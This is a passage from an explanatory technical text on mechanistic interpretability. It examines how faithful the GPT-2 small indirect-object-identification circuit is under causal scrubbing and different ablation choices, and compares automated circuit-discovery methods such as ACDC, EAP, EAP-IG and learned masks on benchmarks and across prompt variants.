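Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. Paths within the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence from the same template with different names. He first allowed every path in the circuit to pass through the MLPs, since the paper had made no claims about them. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

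He then tested a narrower hypothesis that allowed only direct connections between heads in the circuit. The heads that start the process could still receive information by any route, but the Name Movers' keys and values had to come from the first MLP at the two names. This version kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

These standard deviations describe the spread between sentences. With 100 sentences, the uncertainty in the 50% average is only about 6 points, so noise doesn't explain the gap between 50% and the paper's 87%. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. First, resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, because the replacement activations carry information about the wrong names. Second, scrubbing selects paths, while the paper's test selected heads. The paper's test therefore let the Name Movers read the induction heads' output directly, through a connection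 that isn't in the circuit and that scrubbing removed.

Even the 22% comes from a lenient use of the method. Variengien tested which paths carry information, but not what that information is. For example, he did not swap the S-Inhibition heads' outputs between sentences with the same position and token signals. A full causal scrub of the three-step algorithm would permit many more swaps and probably score lower.

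### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues examined in 2024 how far the choice of test affects the result. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then varied the test on the IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness depended on several choices that a reader might easily overlook:

- Ablating edges outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than ablating heads outside it.
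- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads.
- Ablating every head or edge outside the circuit at all positions, and keeping those inside it at all positions, gave lower scores than respecting the positions that Wang and colleagues had specified.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences to obtain the replacement activations raised the score.

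The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges and keeps to the specified positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Variengien's test also blocked connections outside the circuit, but gave 50%. The two tests therefore give opposite results on whether the circuit is too strong or too weak. They use different replacement activations and differ in how finely they separate paths, and neither result shows which difference is responsible.

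The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores, with some individual sentences in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so I wouldn't read much into the extremes. The spread among more typical sentences is more worrying, because scores for the middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

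The choice of ablation also helps define the task, as it did for head 5.6 and the prompts about numbers. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of x's so far at each point in a string. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which deletes that information and breaks the model, but not under resampling, which preserves it.

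### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score alone also doesn't show how well an arbitrary set of components would have done. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce similar artefacts.

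Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already compared circuits with random ones. They tested six circuits from earlier work, two of them in models compiled from known programs. Three of their tests were deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random sentence, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher score.
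- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path usually does.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, but the IOI circuit and a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness, although every head in the circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test.

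Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because a circuit would fail if its logit difference were even slightly too low on nearly every sentence. The other two failures matter more because they indicate that the circuit omits relevant information and includes unnecessary edges.

The comparison with random circuits was much more favourable. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size. It even did more damage than knocking out the entire model, at least when the replacement activations came from altered sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result for the 26 heads and all 144 shows the same pattern. Shi and colleagues did not see this pattern with zero ablation and caution against judging a circuit by knockout damage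 alone.

### What is a partial explanation worth?

The circuit is clearly not an arbitrary selection of heads, but it leaves out much of what the model does. Researchers disagree about how much that incompleteness matters.

Variengien was unsure how to interpret his numbers. They made him less confident in the explanation, but not enough to strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, and that many other paths matter but have no short description. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that its standard for a real circuit was too strict.

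Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored both the IOI paper and the work on causal scrubbing, later described the main contribution of causal scrubbing as "negative results about interpretability". Those results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, or that researchers will be able to. He thinks causal scrubbing didn't catch on partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that they deserve to look bad.

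Some explanations do well on strict tests. One researcher found that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well under causal scrubbing, and Shi and colleagues' compiled circuits passed every strict test. But these results come from tiny models doing simple tasks, so they are only a weak reply to Shlegeris.

It is also unclear what score would be good enough. One of the causal scrubbing authors wrote that they would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at 95%, but didn't know what to make of 20% or 50%. Even an explanation that scores 95% can miss a lot. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10, the model has a loss of 2, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.4. The explanation recovers 95% of the difference between random guessing and the model, but a far smaller language model might also reach 2.4, so the missing 5% could include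 everything that makes the larger model better.

Shlegeris recommends judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some further task. One such task is finding inputs on which a model fails. The IOI circuit has had a modest success at this, since Wang and colleagues used it to predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. But that prediction required only the idea that the model detects repeated names, not the other details of the 26-head circuit.

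## Can an algorithm find the circuit instead?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, deciding at each step which heads to patch next. Conmy and colleagues designed Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) to do this part of the work without a person making those decisions. They describe circuit research as a workflow of three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a score.
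2. Choose the parts to study, such as attention heads or single neurons, and represent the model as a graph of them.
3. Patch the graph repeatedly to remove everything the behaviour doesn't need.

ACDC automates only the third step. Researchers still make the first two choices and, afterwards, have to work out what the surviving components do.

### How ACDC prunes the graph

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries cutting the incoming edges one at a time. It cuts an edge by resampling ablation, with values from an altered prompt such as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names. All earlier cuts stay in place. If G is the model, H the graph before the cut and H′ the graph after it, the cut becomes permanent when

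KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

Both terms are averages over the prompts, and the researcher sets the threshold τ. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The rule applies to each cut separately, so small losses can add up. A thousand cuts that each raise the KL divergence by 0.0005 would all pass at τ = 0.004, yet together they would raise it by 0.5.

The rule also fails when two components can do the same job. Suppose a component has two parents, A and B, and produces the right output if either is active. If ACDC removes A's edge first, the output doesn't change because B is still active, so the edge is removed permanently. When ACDC then removes B's edge, the output is wrong, so it keeps that edge. If it had started with B, it would have kept A's edge instead. Either way, the circuit is faithful but incomplete. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads.

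In most of the ACDC paper's experiments, the algorithm visited later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. In GPT-2 small, it therefore tests the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 before Name Movers 9.9 and 9.6, which probably makes it more likely to drop the backups. For a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, reversing the order within each layer gave better results.

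### How much of the known circuits ACDC recovers

Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small gives more probability to endings above 17. Other researchers had already traced this behaviour, called Greater-Than, by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-made circuit. They involved every type of component in that circuit, but made up only about a quarter of its 262 edges.

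On the IOI task, ACDC returned nine heads in eight minutes on a single GPU, and all nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. This run used 50 sentences from one template and didn't separate the heads' queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

None of the nine heads was a Negative Name Mover. The Negative Name Movers appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ from 0.0575 to about 0.004. ACDC then kept 443 edges, some involving heads that Wang and colleagues never described, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them increases that difference.

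To compare methods across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues treated the hand-made circuit as the correct answer. At each threshold, they calculated what share of that circuit's edges ACDC had kept, and what share of all other edges it had wrongly kept. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing. The third task below, Docstring, is to complete the documentation of a Python function, and uses a small four-layer model.

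| Score and ablation | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, resampling | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Task's own score, resampling | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| KL divergence, zero ablation | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |

With KL divergence and resampling, ACDC did better on all three tasks than the two existing pruning methods that Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison. But switching to another common score or ablation method brings its performance on IOI close to chance. The best setting also varies between models. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with resampling.

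ACDC found the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit using the task's own score, the setting with an area of only 0.461. So one well-chosen threshold can give a clean circuit even where the method does badly overall. Researchers studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to help them identify that threshold.

### Why a hand-made circuit is a doubtful answer key

Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues turned these into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next and adding all the connections to MLPs. Nobody had shown that each of these edges mattered, and Shi and colleagues' tests later suggested that many didn't. An algorithm scored against this list is penalized for leaving out an edge even if that edge is useless.

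The Docstring circuit has similar problems. The researchers who found it by hand had listed two heads that turned out to be irrelevant on the test prompts. They had also missed a head that ACDC found, which they later added themselves. One ACDC circuit with 258 edges had a KL divergence of 0.33 from the model, compared with 0.83 for the hand-found heads with all 464 of their connections. Some of the differences that look like ACDC's mistakes may therefore be errors in the hand-found circuit.

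A more convincing use of ACDC is on a behaviour with no previously known circuit. One group applied it to prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". The circuit it found carried information about gender from the name to the word "is" and then to the end of the prompt. The group then examined the unpatched model and found that the relevant heads attended to the name and to "is", as the circuit implied.

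### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, and larger models have more edges as well as slower runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effects of all edges together. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes two forward passes, one on the original prompt and one on the altered prompt, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The estimated effect of patching an edge on a score L is

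ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the edge's value on the original prompt and e′ its value on the altered one. The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes as e moves away from its original value. Researchers rank the edges by the size of the estimate and keep as many as they want.

EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks above, even though its estimates of patching effects were inaccurate. On the Docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27), and Syed and colleagues found that they tended to be about double the true values. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

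EAP also misses edges where the gradient is zero. Suppose L equals e up to e = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If e is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching the edge lowers L from 1 to 0. But the gradient at e = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP can't use KL divergence as its score either, because the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

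Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging gradients taken at several points between the two prompts. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here the k-th gradient is taken at an input k/m of the way from the altered prompt to the original, made by blending the two prompts' word vectors. They used m = 5. If e in the example changes in proportion to the blend, the five gradients are taken at e = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The first gradient is 1 and the others are 0, so their average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of the true −1, but the edge no longer looks useless.

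Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by faithfulness instead of overlap with a hand-made circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG ranked highly. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

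They also found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with hand-made ones and still be unfaithful, because missing one essential connection can make a circuit fail. This is another reason not to judge methods by overlap.

### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach finds the circuit by training. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its original signal it keeps, with the rest coming from the altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to preserve the model's behaviour, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards 0. Researchers then round the masks to 0 or 1 to get a circuit. Because the masks change together, this approach can account for combinations of edges that methods scoring one edge at a time would miss. But the training can be unstable, and getting a circuit of a different size usually requires retraining.

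Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking of components that works for circuits of every size. At each training step they pick a circuit size at random, let roughly that many of the top-ranked components keep their signals, and adjust the ranking to improve the answer. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a Russian doll. In their comparison, training separate masks for a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

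### How the methods compare on larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters. For each method, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Faithfulness here is a ratio that equals 0 when the circuit performs like the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the intact one.

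They then summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that favour the right answer too strongly as well as those that favour it too weakly. These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
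|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory | too much memory |

EAP-IG did best on average. Surprisingly, patching each edge individually did much worse on Qwen than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because limited compute meant they used fewer prompts for it, and because measuring edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of cutting many together.

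A distance of 0.01 on an eight-billion-parameter model doesn't show that the problem is solved, because small circuits barely affect the score. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only about a hundredth from circuits with fewer than 1%. If a method's circuits failed completely below 1%, its score would worsen by only about 0.01. Arora and colleagues make the same criticism of CPR, which uses the same ten sizes.

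Another problem is that a high CPR doesn't mean a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1. Arora and colleagues' method led the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, so the method is very good at finding components that promote that answer.

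Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure based on how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, which gives much more weight to small circuits. Their method has a smaller lead on this measure, and integrated gradients do slightly better for some types of component. The rankings do seem to identify components that matter in larger models. In Llama-3.1 8B, heads 15.13 and 16.21 ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months, in agreement with earlier work on arithmetic.

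Gradient methods are still changing too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with a modified backward pass called RelP. It reports good results on the benchmark, both for edges between whole heads and MLPs and for single neurons.

### Does a circuit hold for other sentences?

All these methods average over a set of prompts and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence or replacing names with single letters. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They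 then ran that circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant and counted a failure if the circuit fell short of that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
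| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that transferred in both directions. So even a circuit of about 1,600 edges may describe how the model handles one form of sentence rather than the task in general. The total of 43 out of 136 is less informative because about three quarters of the pairs come from the box task. Some of those failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

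Failure in one direction doesn't prove the model uses two mechanisms. A sentence with three people may need everything a sentence with two people needs, plus something more. The larger circuit would then work on both kinds of sentence, while the smaller one would fail on sentences with three people. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit's faithfulness doesn't indicate whether it combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

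One proposal is to group prompts by their EAP-IG scores and then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly and mostly separated the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Better search helps little if the wrong circuit gets the best score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a learned-mask method 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and a task about acronyms. They made every circuit the same size as the hand-made one for that task. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the model or, for Greater-Than, how often it gave a valid year.

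The hand-made IOI circuit matched the model's answer 99.00% of the time. The average was 98.07% for EAP-IG circuits, 94.72% for ACDC, 90.47% for EAP and 85.58% for learned masks, although each run was limited to 30 minutes. The hand-made circuit's high score is consistent with its much lower causal scrubbing scores, because a circuit that halved every logit difference would still give the same name as the model every time.

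Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits from the same method. With resampling, the circuit with the lower KL divergence matched fewer of the model's answers in 13.2% of pairs for learned masks, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

They attribute this to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes what the components inside it receive, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replaced signals rather than because it computes what the model normally computes. To test this, they took 100 pairs that KL divergence had ranked wrongly and restored the model's normal signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 of them, at least one such restoration reversed the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

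This supports their explanation, but less strongly than 96 out of 100 suggests, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and a ranking of two circuits can easily flip. It would be just as important to know how often the same restorations spoil a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

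They also used resampling to measure how often a circuit matches the model's answers, so this measure is open to the same distortion and can't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism that the model normally uses. With resampling, the circuit that KL divergence wrongly preferred matched only one to two percentage points fewer answers on average. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt the difference is about three to six answers out of 300. Some of these wrong preferences are probably due to noise.

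With zero ablation, KL divergence chose the worse circuit in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for learned masks the average loss was nearly 12 points, which noise is unlikely to explain. But the reference measure still used resampling, so part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the two kinds of ablation. Miller and colleagues had already shown that the same circuit can get different scores under different kinds of ablation.
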